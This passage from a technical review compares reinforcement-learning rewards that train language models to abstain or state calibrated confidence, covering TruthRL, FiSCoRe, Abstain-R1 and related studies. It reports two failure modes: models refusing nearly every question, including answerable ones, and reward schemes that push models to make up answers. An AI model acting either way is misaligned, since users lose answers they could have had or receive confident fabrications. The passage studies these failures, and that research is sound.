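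Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels. Xu and colleagues used heuristic rules to assign the direct rewards, while RLKF's reward model learned from its own set of 10,000 arithmetic questions. Wei and colleagues used a different algorithm and a language model as the grader. The conflicting results do show that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 don't guarantee a good result.

*TruthRL* also comes closest to testing relabelling between rounds. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with DPO, rebuilt the preference pairs and repeated the process. The average score with retrieval rose from −10.1 after the first DPO training to 12.6 after three more rounds, then fell to −2.0 after a fourth. Because a further round can lower the score, a builder who relabels in rounds should keep every checkpoint and choose among them using separate questions.

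### Rewarding stated confidence

A reward can train a model to report how sure it is and leave the decision to abstain for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for miscalibrated forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

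Some penalties for miscalibration lack this property. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns an average reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a base Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model got 62.1% of the test questions right, compared with 63.0% after correctness-only training. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other datasets the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after correctness-only training, which is still far too large for users to rely on its stated confidence.

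This method needs no knowledge labels, but the model always answers, so the builder has to add a rule that withholds answers below a confidence threshold. The builder can change this threshold without retraining if the model's confidence is accurate on the product's own questions.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* describes FiSCoRe, which replaces the percentage with "sure" or "unsure" and treats "unsure" as an abstention. The current model attempts each question ten times, and FiSCoRe groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The confidence reward goes to "sure" attempts in groups of at least five and to "unsure" attempts in smaller groups. FiSCoRe also rewards correct answers, so it needs reference answers even though it stores no labels.

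FiSCoRe also misses wrong answers that never vary, as semantic entropy does. For these answers, the confidence reward goes to the attempts that include "sure". The accuracy reward can't correct this, because it is zero for a wrong answer whichever confidence word follows. Damani and colleagues' reward would penalise that confidence.

### Labels for the question instead of the model

Some reinforcement learning methods use a fixed label for whether anyone could answer the question. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) first trained four models on maths problems without including unanswerable ones. They rewarded only correct answers, although they invited the model in every prompt to say "I don't know". After training, three of the models refused at most 9% of the questions in each of three test sets of unanswerable questions.

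They then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable by deleting or altering necessary information. The reward was 1 when k(x) · c(x, y) = 1, as in Yang and colleagues' definition of honesty, but here k indicated whether the problem was answerable. The same three models now refused 70–99% of the unanswerable questions. Their maths accuracy fell by at most 5 points on the larger test sets and by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

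These refusal rates may overstate what the models learned. After training on maths, the models refused 70–99% of SelfAware's unanswerable factual questions, but all five answerable sets in the main comparison were maths. A model that refused most factual questions, including those it could answer, would have scored just as well. The training labels were also imperfect, as Shi and colleagues found that about 13% of a sample of the altered problems failed to meet their criteria.

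In Abstain-R1, Liang and colleagues reward a useful explanation as well as the refusal. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1.0 if the model also identifies what is missing. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. The model also gets a separate reward for using the right format.

Under that last set of rewards, a model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question loses more by admitting it than by making something up. Shi and colleagues' reward is milder but still favours guessing, because a wrong answer and a refusal both receive zero reward. These methods teach a model to recognise faulty questions, but they should be combined with a penalty for wrong answers if the model is also meant to admit ignorance.

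### How training gets stuck

GRPO can't reward an abstention that never occurs. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, they all earn −1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model abstains on 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one abstention is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%.

The smallest model in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, probably refused too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce refusals. With the same 10% of unanswerable problems in its training data, it refused only 1% of the paper's own unanswerable test problems and 35% of SelfAware's.

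Goldberg's remedy was to begin with supervised examples of abstention, and Liang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with and without them. Without the examples, reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on unanswerable test questions from 9.4% to 65.1%, close to the 68.1% reached with them, so the model's occasional refusals gave it enough to reinforce. But the model explained what was missing on only 8.5% of the questions, compared with 55.1% with the examples, so the examples mattered more for this harder behaviour. A prompt that offers abstention as an option, as in *TruthRL*, may be enough for a plain "I don't know".

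A model can fail in the opposite way by abstaining on everything. A group of eight abstentions also has no variation in reward, so the reward can't correct a model that always abstains. In three experiments, models came close to always abstaining.

| Change to the method | What the model did |
|---|---|
| TruthRL with a rule-based grader in place of a model judge | Abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right |
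| FiSCoRe without the accuracy reward | Abstained on almost every TriviaQA question |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for refusing answerable questions | Refused 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4% |

In the first case, the rules presumably marked many right answers wrong, which made abstaining look like the only safe choice. A grading error in a stored label affects one target, but the same error in a reward recurs every time the model gives the affected answer, so the model learns to avoid that answer. In the second case, the model could earn the full confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and saying it was unsure.

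### Rewards compared with supervised labels

Reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage on kinds of question that weren't in training. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model got 83.0% right. The model trained on supervised knowledge labels declined to answer 91.3% and got 2.4% right, while the model trained with reinforcement learning, TruthRL, declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

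The supervised baseline in *TruthRL* was at a disadvantage, however, because its "known" label required only one correct response in 256. A question with 1% accuracy would be labeled known about 92% of the time. The model was trained to answer such questions and then lost a point for each wrong answer. This doesn't explain all of TruthRL's lead. Without retrieval, the supervised Qwen model answered few questions and still got only 46% of those right, compared with 59% for TruthRL.

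The FiSCoRe paper provides a better test of whether fixed labels are the problem. It compares a supervised baseline with a method that uses the same semantic-entropy training data but trains with GRPO. The table gives Llama-3-8B's combined score for answering and abstaining after training on ParaRel alone.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
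| Semantic entropy, supervised | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Semantic entropy, GRPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

On the three unfamiliar datasets, about 70% of FiSCoRe's gain over the supervised semantic-entropy method came with the switch to GRPO, and the new reward added the rest. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter more than removing the stored signal, though the combined score has the faults already described.

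In other comparisons, which model is better depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues trained one model on arithmetic with supervised targets and compared it with RLKF on GSM8K. The supervised model got 4.7% right and 15.5% wrong, and declined the rest. RLKF got 17.0% right and 40.4% wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the supervised model as overly conservative, but it is the better choice if c is above about 0.5. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Abstain-R1 got 57.2% of answerable questions right, ten points more than the model trained on extra DeepSeek replies for the same number of steps, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined was ten points lower.

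There is less evidence on how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on A100 processors to train a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. Sampling doesn't necessarily account for the extra compute. One pass of FiSCoRe generates ten responses per question, as many as a typical labelling run and far fewer than the 256 in *TruthRL*. But reinforcement learning also has to grade and train on all ten, and it needs a new set for every further pass, whereas saved labels can be reused for several supervised runs on the same starting model.

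### What the builder still has to supply

Without the knowledge label, the builder still has to do most of the preparation. All of these rewards need reference answers except those that deal with unanswerable questions or, as in part of RLKF, rely on agreement. The builder also has to screen the questions. For example, the reference list may have only one of the Harry Potter film's two release dates. If the model gives each date half the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, its average reward is zero, the same as for abstaining. With any larger penalty, training teaches the model to decline a question it can answer.

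A grader used for rewards needs at least as much checking as one used for labelling, because the model learns whatever phrasing the grader rewards. Wei and colleagues rescored TruthRL's CRAG results with two other model judges and got 35.6 and 39.7, close to the original 37.2. The model therefore probably hadn't just learned one judge's preferences, although different judges can make the same mistake.

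Finally, the builder has to choose the penalty, and the usual value of 1 is too low for some questions. A blind guess between two options is right half the time, so it earns zero on average and the model has no reason to abstain. With m equally likely options, guessing stops paying only when

c > 1/(m − 1).

To discourage blind guesses, the penalty for a wrong answer must be above 1 on a yes-or-no question and above 1/3 on a four-option question. It should be higher still if a wrong answer would do users more harm than these minimums reflect.
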